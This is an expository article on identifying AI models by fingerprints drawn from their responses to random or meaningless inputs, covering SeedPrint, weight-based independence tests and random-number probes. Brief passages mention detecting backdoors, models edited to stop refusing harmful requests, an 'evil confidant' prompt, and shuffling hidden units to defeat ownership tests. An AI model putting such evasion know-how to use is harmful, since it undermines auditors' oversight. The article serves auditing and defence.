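# Fingerprinting AI models by their responses to meaningless or random inputs

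## What a model fingerprint is and what counts as a meaningless input

Model fingerprinting is a set of methods for recognising a trained AI model by its responses. An investigator sends the model a batch of probes, which are inputs meant to measure the response rather than to get a useful answer. The investigator then records the responses and compares them with those of models already on file. Probes do not have to make sense. A language model still produces an output when it receives a string of random words, as does an image classifier (a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) when it receives something like television static. That output is often distinctive to the model.

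Fingerprinting methods grew out of ownership disputes. Copying a good network costs far less than training one, so owners wanted a way to show that a rival's product was theirs. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) fingerprints an image classifier by the labels it gives to data points near its decision boundary, where its answer flips from one category to another. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) still described proof of ownership as the main application, but they also wanted to identify an unknown model when the investigator has no particular suspect. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, recounts that fingerprinting helped reveal a student group's plagiarism of a language model called MiniCPM. It also describes a newer worry that, when customers can reach a model only through an API (an interface by which one program sends queries to another), the provider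 may quietly swap in a cheaper model and keep charging for the better one. Safety auditors have a harder goal, which is to learn from such responses whether a model has a hidden trait or a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a rare input switches on.

### How a language model turns an input into an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vectors with the model's weights, the many numbers adjusted during training, and applies simple nonlinear functions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the logarithm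 of a token's probability is its log-probability.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four continuations. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The procedure doesn't check whether the input means anything, so a random string goes through the same arithmetic as a sensible question and also produces a full set of probabilities. This makes it possible to probe a model with meaningless input.

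Operators can change how random the draw is by setting the temperature, a number τ that divides every logit before softmax. The probability of token i then becomes exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ), where u_i is its logit. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 100 makes the four words almost equally likely. An investigator who sees only the sampled text therefore has to repeat a probe many times to estimate the underlying probabilities. An unannounced change of temperature will also look like a change in the model.

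Before training, a model's weights are random numbers determined by the seed of a random number generator. This starting state is called the initialisation. Pretraining then adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Quantisation stores the finished weights at lower precision, for example 8 bits each instead of 32, to make the model smaller and faster. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's input, where the user doesn't see it, and it doesn't change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. An instance is a model together with its deployment settings (the exact weights, system prompt, temperature and quantisation).

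### Extraction and verification

A fingerprint is a set of measurements of a model's responses or internals that is stable for that model and different for other models. Asking a model for the capital of France gives a very stable measurement but doesn't identify the model, because nearly every competent model gives the same answer.

Shao and colleagues split fingerprinting into two stages. Extraction takes a source model and returns its fingerprint, a compressed record of its distinctive characteristics. Verification takes that fingerprint and a suspicious model, and returns 1 if the suspicious model's fingerprint is similar enough and 0 otherwise. Most methods decide this by computing a similarity score and comparing it with a threshold. A more lenient threshold catches more real copies but also misidentifies more independently developed models as copies.

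Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use both stages in *SeedPrints*. To extract the fingerprint, they feed a model many random inputs, average its output vectors, and list the output positions with the lowest averages. They do the same for a second model and keep the positions on both lists. To verify it, they use a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) to test whether the value at each shared position rises and falls across the random inputs in the same order in both models. They compare these correlations with those between two tables of random numbers, and declare a common origin when the p-value, the chance of a result this strong without any real association, is below 0.01. Pairs of models with different seeds gave p-values between 0.21 and 0.68. An untrained model and its own trained descendant always gave a p-value below 0.01, and in one case it was 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

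Maho and colleagues use "detection" for testing a single suspicion about which model the target is, and "identification" for finding the model's name. Identification is much easier as a closed-set problem, in which the target is certain to be among the reference models. In the open-set version, the target may be a model the investigator has never seen, so "none of these" has to be a possible answer.

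The word "fingerprint" is also used in this literature for a mark that an owner deliberately embeds in a model, which causes a good deal of confusion. For example, an owner can train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase and later use the phrase to prove ownership. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, call such a mark a watermark and reserve "fingerprint" for characteristics that the model has anyway. They note that one research group has published the secret-phrase technique as "instructional fingerprinting" and another as "backdoor watermarking". Another survey, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), uses "fingerprint" for both kinds and calls them intrinsic and invasive. The narrow sense is more useful for studying meaningless inputs, because a response that nobody planned may carry traces of the model's training and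 origin, while a planted reply shows what the owner put there.

### What the investigator can see

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights and can read every hidden state. Black-box access provides only the outputs, usually text from an API. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which puts them between the two.

Reliability depends heavily on how much access a method has to the model. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 instances derived from seven base models, and tested how well eight fingerprinting methods could match instances to their source. They scored the methods by AUC, the probability that a method rates a real descendant as more similar to the source than an unrelated model. Random guessing scores 0.5. The two methods that read the weights directly reached 0.99, while the best of the four black-box methods reached 0.71.

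In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) motivate their fingerprinting method by analysing a single network unit that computes y = f(wx + k), where x is the input, w a weight, k a constant and f a nonlinear function. Because f compresses its input, the output y retains only part of the information about w. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is w·f′(wx + k), which still has w as a plain factor. Under a first-order approximation, and for normally distributed inputs, they prove that the derivative carries more than four times as much Fisher information (a standard statistical measure) about w as the output does. The proof covers one unit rather than a whole language model, so it doesn't guarantee that the method works. The method estimates the derivative without access to the model's internals, by replacing words in a prompt with near-equivalents and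 measuring how much the response changes. It outperformed earlier black-box methods on LeaFBench.

The probes a tester can use also depend on their access to the model. An API accepts text, so an outsider can send random words, but only someone who has the weights can bypass the vocabulary and feed random vectors into the first layer.

### Four kinds of probe

The simplest meaningless input is noise, such as an image of random pixels or a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Tong and colleagues gave an untrained model 10,000 such sequences of 1,024 tokens each. For 80% of them, the model's predicted next token came from the same roughly one-fifth of the vocabulary, and which tokens it predicted most often depended on the seed. For their detection method, they used random vectors instead of tokens, because a random string of real tokens might contain a fragment of the training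 data and trigger a memorised continuation. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also uses random vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

Optimised nonsense can look like noise to a human reader, but an algorithm has searched for it using a particular model. TRAP and ProFLingo, two methods that Shao and colleagues review in *SoK*, search for a string that forces the source model to give a chosen answer, such as a designated number or a false statement. RoFL, also in the survey, starts with an unlikely token sequence, takes the model's reply as the target, and then adjusts the prompt until variants of the model give the same reply. Unlike noise, these adversarial fingerprints contain a lot of information about the model they were made for, but the search is slow. In the survey's timing test, TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds, while the fastest white-box methods took under 50.

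A request such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" is meaningful, and the model has to understand it to answer with a number in the range. The choice among the permitted answers is arbitrary. Nothing in the question favours 42 over 58, so any steady preference must come from the model or its settings. Since the request draws on the ability to follow instructions, there is no reason to assume that it measures the same thing as a string of random tokens.

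The remaining kind of probe is ordinary material unrelated to the property under test. Some black-box methods take their prompts from Wikipedia or from everyday conversations with chatbots. In experiments with more than 1,000 image classifiers, Maho and colleagues found that unmodified photographs were enough to tell the models apart. When the target was one of the known models, they could often identify it in fewer than three queries. Whether a text counts as unrelated depends on the property being tested. A recipe is unrelated if an auditor suspects a hidden political bias, but not if the auditor suspects that the model was fine-tuned on cookbooks.

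### Four questions that a match might answer

If two models give matching responses, an investigator might conclude that they have identical weights. A stronger conclusion is that they are the same instance, with the same system prompt, temperature and quantisation as well. A weaker one is that they share a lineage, meaning that both descend from the same trained weights or at least from the same initialisation. A student model that starts from fresh weights and learns to imitate a teacher's outputs (distillation) does not share the teacher's lineage in this sense, even if it sounds very similar.

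The last possible conclusion is that the two models have learned the same algorithm, or procedure for getting from an input to an answer. Two classifiers may agree on almost every photograph of wolves and dogs even though one uses the shape of the animal and the other uses the snow in the background. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar outputs can come from different internal representations. *CircuitPrint* takes its fingerprint from circuits, the internal pathways that carry out a computation, though its purpose is again to protect ownership.

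Two copies of one instance have the same weights, and models with the same weights share both a lineage and an algorithm. But models can share a lineage or an algorithm without matching in the other respects. A fine-tuned copy is the simplest example. It descends from the original, but its weights have changed and it may respond quite differently. On the fine-tuned models in LeaFBench, the two methods that compare weights still scored an AUC of 0.98. The four that compare outputs scored between 0.51 and 0.62, so by their measurements the copies' responses were hardly more like the original's than those of unrelated models.

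A mismatch between fingerprints needs the same care. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on identical data write distinguishable text even if only the initialisation or the order of the data differed, although their behaviour tended to converge with longer training. A fingerprint can therefore show beyond doubt that two models differ, even when only the random seed caused the difference. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the difference affects what users see or the risks that concern safety auditors.

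Responses to meaningless inputs can already reveal a model's lineage in some cases, since the test by Tong and colleagues recovers it from noise if the investigator can read logits or hidden states. Of the four questions, which algorithm the model learned looks the hardest to answer this way, because training never directly shaped the model's behaviour on noise, and the model may not handle noise by the same procedure it uses on real data.

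## Why models that agree on real data respond differently to noise

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. Any part of the weights that has no effect on those errors keeps its random values from initialisation. Noise can expose this part because noise varies in ways that the training data do not. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where it is exact.

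### The linear case

A linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) responds to an input x with the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, improves the weights in small steps. For squared error, each step adds η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ to the weights, where xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its correct answer and η is a small constant that sets the step size. The expression in brackets is a single number, so every step is a sum of multiples of training inputs and lies in their span, the set of all such sums. Any component of the weights perpendicular to this span therefore keeps its initial value, however long training lasts.

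Suppose that the third coordinate is zero in every training example and that the correct answer is always x₁ + 2x₂. Two models start from different seeds, one with a third weight of 0.7 and the other with −0.5. Given enough varied examples, training brings the first two weights of both models to 1 and 2 but never changes the third, so the models end up with weights (1, 2, 0.7) and (1, 2, −0.5). Both return 5 on the input (3, 1, 0), and they agree on every other input whose third coordinate is zero. On the noise input (0.5, −1, 1), the first returns 0.5 − 2 + 0.7 = −0.8 and the second returns 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −2.0. Their outputs differ by 1.2 times the third coordinate, where 1.2 is the difference between the random starting values of their third weights.

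Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve the general linear case. They split the weights along the principal directions of the data, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the data vary in that direction. If the training answers contain no noise, the gap between a weight and its target shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt/τ), where t is training time and τ is a constant. When λ is zero, the gap never shrinks, and they call these directions a frozen subspace. When λ is small, closing the gap takes about τ/λ, so training may stop while the weight still keeps much of its initial value.

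Small eigenvalues matter because real data seldom have zero variance in any direction. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. The photographs vary only slightly in the remaining directions.

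### What carries over to deep networks

Melamed and colleagues prove that part of the linear result holds for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training still changes each hidden unit's weights only by multiples of training inputs, so the weights' component outside the data's subspace doesn't change. But the network's output is sensitive to input changes outside that subspace. If k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace, the output's gradient in those dimensions is very likely to be at least √(kℓ/2md). With half the units active and half the dimensions outside the subspace, this bound is about 0.35. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, but they saw the same sensitivity in small experiments that trained every layer, including some with deeper networks.

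Weight decay, a common addition to training, weakens the effect by pulling every weight slightly towards zero. Each step multiplies the frozen component by the same factor. If that factor is 0.99997, about 5% of the component remains after 100,000 steps. Its direction doesn't change, however, so a comparison that ignores scale might still detect it.

In a deep nonlinear network, the response to noise reflects both what remains from initialisation and what the network has learned. The frozen component belongs to the first layer, and its effect passes through later layers that training did change. Those layers receive hidden states instead of raw data, and the hidden states shift throughout training, so a direction that is unused at the start may be used later.

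Language models contain one nearly exact instance of the linear case. The first layer looks up a vector for each input token, and a training step changes only the vectors of tokens that appear in it. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a token is absent from the training data, its input vector stays at its initial value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. This holds only for models with separate input and output tables, because every training step updates the output vectors of all tokens, and in a shared table those are also the input vectors. In the models they tested, they typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. A sequence of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random would contain roughly one to ten of these, whereas ordinary text would rarely contain any.

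Other evidence suggests that different models should respond to noise similarly. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of image and text networks trained on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the overall frequency of each category. The hidden states of unfamiliar inputs fit the later weight matrices poorly and shrink as they pass through the layers, until constants stored in the network mostly determine the output. Two models trained on the same data would therefore drift towards the same constant, whatever their random seeds.

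Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern, including adversarial inputs, and don't claim to know exactly when it holds. They also measured average distance from the constant, which can be small even if each model deviates from it in its own way. Any fingerprint in the responses to noise would have to come from these deviations, which may be slight.

### Token preferences in untrained transformers

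Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that alternates attention layers, which mix information between positions, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. *Transformers Are Born Biased* fed untrained transformers thousands of sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and recorded which next token received the highest logit for each sequence. To compare initialization seeds fairly, it kept the tables that convert tokens to vectors and hidden states to logits fixed, and varied only the layers in between.

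If an untrained model had no bias toward particular tokens, each of about 50,000 tokens would come first in roughly 0.002% of the sequences. The table gives the results for a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights.

| Seed | Sequence length | ID of most predicted token | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 64 | 23062 | 3.95% |
| 42 | 256 | 23062 | 6.20% |
| 42 | 1,024 | 23062 | 6.35% |
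| 43 | 64 | 20694 | 5.20% |
| 43 | 256 | 20694 | 7.45% |
| 43 | 1,024 | 20694 | 10.20% |

The preferred token depends on the seed and stays the same at every sequence length, and the preference is stronger in longer sequences. The researchers describe this as a general property of transformers, but their results for smaller models are less clear. In a small LLaMA-style model, the top token came first in only six to nine of 10,000 sequences, and it changed with the sequence length for both seeds. Those counts are still higher than chance would produce, but a single favoured token would be a poor fingerprint for that model.

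### Why the hidden states contract

The preference arises because the final hidden states of different random sequences point in similar directions. The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector, so the token whose vector is best aligned with the shared direction often gets the highest logit. In a check on 100 untrained models, the best-aligned token was also the most frequently predicted one in 76% of cases.

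Researchers measure this leaning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a 12-layer model, final hidden states from different sequences had an average similarity of 0.46. The average was 0.25 with the attention layers removed and about 0.0001 with the MLPs removed, so the MLPs start the contraction and attention strengthens it.

An MLP multiplies its input by one random matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second random matrix. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each unit's average output is positive. The second matrix turns this shared positive part into a vector whose direction depends only on the random weights, and every input acquires some of it. For two independent Gaussian inputs to a very wide layer, the expected cosine similarity rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. If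 ρ is the similarity before a further layer, the similarity after it is

(1/π) [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ].

A second layer gives a similarity of 0.49, and the similarity approaches 1 with more layers. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, it stays at zero.

Attention at initialisation does little more than average the vectors at all positions so far. Averaging cancels what differs between the vectors and keeps what they share. Suppose that each of T vectors in a sequence has length 1 and that any two of them, from the same or different sequences, have a similarity of 1/π after one MLP. The averages of two sequences then have an expected dot product of 1/π, and each average has an expected squared length of 1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T. Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine similarity of

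T / (T + π − 1).

At T = 128 this is about 0.98, and the researchers measured 0.98 in a simulation. At T = 16 it would be 0.88, which fits the table, where preferences are stronger for longer sequences. The derivation leaves out the normalisation and shortcut connections of a real transformer, which preserve some of the differences between inputs. That helps explain why the full model reached only 0.46.

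### The SeedPrint algorithm

Training largely overwrites these preferences, but traces remain. The researchers trained a model with seed 42 for one pass over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared it at intervals with its untrained version. They looked at the 50 dimensions of the final hidden state with the highest average values on random inputs. In these dimensions, the responses of the trained and untrained models correlated slightly more than those of models with different seeds, though the two sets of correlations overlapped. SeedPrint, the fingerprinting method from the previous section, uses this small difference to test whether models share a lineage.

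The investigator feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors, records the logits or final hidden states, and keeps the dimensions that are among the m highest on average in both models. For each of these dimensions, the investigator computes Kendall's tau between the two models' responses. Tau is the number of input pairs that the two models rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. To simulate two unrelated models, the investigator puts two tables of Gaussian random numbers through the same selection and correlation steps. The investigator then uses a one-sided t-test or Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the models' correlations are higher than the simulated ones, again with a threshold of 0.01.

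The simulated baseline avoids the need to collect thousands of unrelated models. The researchers compared it with real correlations from about 2,500 pairs of untrained models, which also followed a bell curve centred on zero.

In the earlier version, Tong and colleagues select the lowest averages instead of the highest, reasoning that training mostly lowers the scores of wrong tokens and disturbs their relative order less. The two papers report identical p-values for the main hidden-state tests despite their different selection rules, so it is unclear which rule produced them.

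### Results on trained models

In the main experiments, the researchers trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models with four different seeds on about 10 billion tokens of OpenWebText, in exactly the same order. Every trained model matched its own initialisation. When the researchers compared trained models with the initialisations of others, the t-test on hidden states gave p-values of 0.035, 0.385, 0.388 and 0.426, so training on identical data did not create a false match at the 0.01 threshold. The results for Qwen-style models led to the same conclusions, with a lowest cross-seed p-value of 0.026. Eight comparisons are too few to establish how often the test would falsely match unrelated models.

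The researchers compared SeedPrint with four existing methods that score similarity, and counted a score above 0.8 as a match. Intrinsic compares the spread of the attention weights in each layer. REEF compares hidden states using CKA, a score for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. PCS takes the cosine similarity of all the weights, and ICS does the same for combinations of weights that simple rearrangements don't change. None of them matched the trained models to their initialisations, and for seed 123 their scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.58.

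In a second experiment, the researchers took a model trained on OpenWebText and continued training it on either TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) or The Stack (computer code). They did the same with a model that had a different seed, to serve as a decoy. SeedPrint's column shows p-values, where a low value means a match, and the other columns show similarity scores.

| Further training | Descendant of the base model? | SeedPrint (U test) | Intrinsic | REEF | PCS | ICS |
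|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Yes | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| TinyStories | No | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| The Stack | Yes | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.123 |
| The Stack | No | 0.83 | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.301 | 0.026 |

SeedPrint was correct in all four cases. The other four methods all missed the descendant trained on code, partly because of the fixed threshold of 0.8. PCS and ICS both scored the real descendant clearly higher than the decoy, so a better threshold might have separated the two. REEF scored the decoy higher than the descendant.

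The researchers then tested models that other developers had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama-2-7B. SeedPrint matched all of them to Llama-2-7B, but the evidence was weaker for the most heavily retrained models. The p-value was 10⁻⁴¹ after 5 million tokens of fine-tuning, 0.0005 for a medical model after 48 billion, and 0.002 for Code Llama after 500 billion.

### How strong the evidence is

The correlation that survives training is tiny. Tong and colleagues put it at about 0.006 for token probabilities, which means the two models rank only 50.3% of input pairs in the same order. With 10,000 random inputs, a single dimension would typically show a correlation of about 0.007 in either direction by chance, so the test works only because it pools many dimensions. It also treats the dimensions as independent evidence, which could make p-values too small if they are correlated in a real model.

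The continued-training and Llama-2 experiments, which produced the most impressive p-values, compare models that share trained weights as well as an initialisation. A match could come from either, so it doesn't show that the seed itself survived. Only the experiments that start from untrained models isolate the seed, and those used small networks and about 10 billion tokens. Neither paper matches a large commercial-scale model to its own random starting weights. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of how the initial bias interacts with training, and that the method needs testing on the largest models.

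Another limitation is that SeedPrint in practice requires the model's weights, because it takes random vectors as input and needs all the logits or the final hidden states. An investigator with the weights can also compare them directly, which worked just as well on ordinary descendants. On 58 models from LeaFBench, SeedPrint reached an overall AUC of 0.992, against 0.995 for Intrinsic and 0.994 for ICS. SeedPrint does better in unusual cases, such as a model early in training or one retrained on very different data.

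### Testing independence from the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the models' weights and obtain firmer statistical guarantees. Their null hypothesis is that two models began from independent random initialisations. They count such models as independent even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

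Their method relies on the fact that the hidden units in an MLP have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues assume that every ordering is equally likely at initialisation, and that shuffling the units before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. Standard training algorithms such as SGD and Adam satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, if the two models are independent, shuffled copies of the first should resemble the second as much as the original does. The investigator makes T shuffled copies and counts how many are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. Apart from the handling of ties, the p-value is that count plus one, divided by T + 1. It is exact and requires no assumptions about the second model's training.

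With 99 copies the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. For each MLP, they match the hidden units of the two models one-to-one so that the overall similarity is as high as possible. In related models, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. A rank correlation measures how closely the matching follows this order, and a standard formula combines the p-values from all the layers. The units can be compared by their weights or by their activations, which Zhu and colleagues obtained by feeding the models tokens drawn uniformly at random.

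A test that aligns thousands of hidden units in every layer correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For Code Llama and Llama 2, its p-value was too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷), compared with SeedPrint's 0.002. The comparison is imperfect because the tests use different statistics, but aligning hidden units evidently captures much more of the shared ancestry than comparing final outputs does.

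A thief could defeat the exact tests by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. Shuffling the dimensions of the hidden state should also defeat SeedPrint, because a given random vector would no longer be an equivalent input to both models. Zhu and colleagues developed a test that is more robust to shuffling. Many MLPs contain two matrices whose units have to be shuffled together, so the test matches the two models' units using each matrix separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. It doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but on 141 independent model pairs its output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid p-value should be. The test still detected the relationship between models after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual MLPs from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

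### Origin and behaviour

A shared seed is evidence of where a model came from but a poor guide to what it will do, because training can turn the same starting weights into very different final ones. In the linear example, a third model with weights (−3, 5, 0.7) would return 0.7 on the noise input (0, 0, 1), just as the first model does, but the two would disagree on almost all real data. The first two models, whose third weights are 0.7 and −0.5, respond differently to noise but are interchangeable on real data.

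Zhu and colleagues found the same separation in real language models. They compared next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Llama 2 was further from its own descendant, Code Llama, than from the original Llama or Amber, a model trained by a different organisation, even though those two started from independent weights. The closest model in behaviour was therefore not the closest by lineage. Shared initialisation can still affect behaviour indirectly. When a student model is distilled on noise, for example, how much it learns from its teacher depends partly on whether the two started from the same weights.

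## Identifying language models by asking for random numbers and bits

Some fingerprinting methods need only black-box access to a model, whereas SeedPrint in practice needs its weights. The investigator asks the model for something random, such as a number between 1 and 100 or a string of coin flips. Models give some answers much more often than others, and these biases differ enough between models to serve as a fingerprint.

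### Why the answers are not random

The sampler is the software that draws each token from a model's probabilities. Asking for random numbers can fingerprint a model only if these probabilities are uneven. If two models both gave each number from 1 to 100 a probability of 1%, their answers would be indistinguishable.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed these probabilities directly for 18 lines of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, so that an answer of 17 would not also count as an answer of 1. Ansari measured unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For the range 1 to 30, the distance is 0 for a uniform distribution and about 0.97 for a model that always gives the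 same number.

Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good answers) made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare. For Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, the distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The most likely answer of the untuned Qwen3-1.7B was also 17, with a probability of 0.178, but its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Top-p truncation, a common sampler setting that discards unlikely tokens, added a median of only 0.035 to the distance, so most of the bias was already in the models' probabilities.

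Nearly all tuned models share some habits, which therefore do little to tell them apart. They almost never answer with either end of the range, and they avoid multiples of 10. For the range 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. Wider ranges are more useful because no number was the favourite in more than 42% of combinations. Forbidding the favourite can also expose another preference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that answered 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 52% of the time.

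In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for longer answers, in the form of random sequences of two symbols such as the words "car" and "sun", and compared the probabilities of the two tokens at every step. They counted the probabilities as near-equal if the larger was less than twice the smaller, which was generally true of under 25% of steps. At the other steps, the model gave one symbol at least twice the probability of the other. Sampling can still produce the less likely symbol, as it does three times in ten with a 70–30 split, but over hundreds of symbols these biases create recognisable patterns, such as too many or too few repeats.

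The symbols 0 and 1 were an exception. Models gave them near-equal probabilities more often than other pairs, and the sequences averaged 0.74 on a set of randomness tests, compared with 0.46 for the other pairs. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models may have learned what random binary strings look like because such strings are common in training data.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

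Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, fingerprinted 165 models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The study used ten tasks, including naming a random number, letter, animal or city, naming a favourite colour, and flipping a coin. Bruckner wrote each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and sent each of the 40 prompts to each model 30 times at a temperature of 1, or 15 times if the model was expensive. Bruckner turned off step-by-step reasoning so that each answer came directly from the model's next-token probabilities. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44.

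Prompting in several languages helps identify a model because its preferences can change with the language. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" in Chinese, English and Spanish but leaned towards "heads" in French.

For a number from 1 to 100 in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57. To compare two such sets of answers, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

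JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)].

Suppose that one model answers 42 with probability 0.6 and 73 with probability 0.4, and that another answers 42 with probability 0.2 and 73 with probability 0.8. The average distribution M is then 0.4 for 42 and 0.6 for 73. The two sums are

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) = 0.117

0.2 log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) = 0.132,

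and half of their total is about 0.12 bits. This is also the average amount of information that one answer gives about which model produced it, if both were equally likely beforehand. Certainty would take one full bit, so an investigator would need more than eight answers even in the ideal case.

Bruckner averages the divergence over all prompts for which both models gave at least ten valid answers. To check that the fingerprints were stable, Bruckner also split each model's answers in half. The median divergence on a single prompt was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. The same-model value isn't zero because each half contains only about 15 answers, so the estimated distributions differ by chance.

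Bruckner then tested whether the fingerprints could support a claim such as "this service is running model X". The investigator accepts the claim if the service's divergence from X's stored fingerprint is below a threshold. At the threshold where the test rejected genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, the error rate (called the equal error rate) was 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight randomly chosen prompts, and 23.3% with one.

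These figures reflect favourable conditions, because both halves of each genuine pair came from the same period and mix of providers. When Bruckner compared copies of a model from different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880, although some of those copies may really have differed.

The fingerprints also carry some information about lineage. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which was correct for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance. One model trained from DeepSeek V3 was closest to three DeepSeek models. But a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy fine-tuning can overwrite the signs of ancestry. Consistent with this, Ansari found that a model's favourite number before instruction tuning did not predict its favourite afterwards.

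### Recognising a model's settings

Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS for regulators who have tested a particular configuration of a model and want to know whether the deployed instance is still the one that passed. Such a fingerprint should detect changes to settings such as the system prompt or temperature, since a new system prompt may alter the model's behaviour considerably. A fingerprint for ownership disputes should survive these changes, because it has to identify a stolen model even after its settings have been changed.

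The study covered 237 model instances. Most came from running each of 25 open-weight models at four temperatures and with four system prompts. One prompt asked for safe answers, one told the model to play an evil confidant, and the other two assigned a conservative or a liberal persona. The rest were 32 quantised instances and five models whose weights had been edited so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

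FLIPS prompts an instance for 500 symbols drawn uniformly at random from a pair of tokens. It converts the answer to bits and computes statistics from a test suite that the US standards agency NIST published for checking random number generators. One statistic is the number of runs, or blocks of identical bits. The sequence 0101010101 has ten runs, whereas ten fair coin flips produce 5.5 on average. Other statistics measure the balance of zeros and ones, or how often a one follows each combination of the previous three bits.

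These numbers go into XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Richardeau and colleagues trained it on about 300 answers per instance. For every new answer, it returns a probability for each instance, and FLIPS adds the logarithms of each instance's probabilities over all the answers. FLIPS first picks the base model in this way, then the most likely instance of that model.

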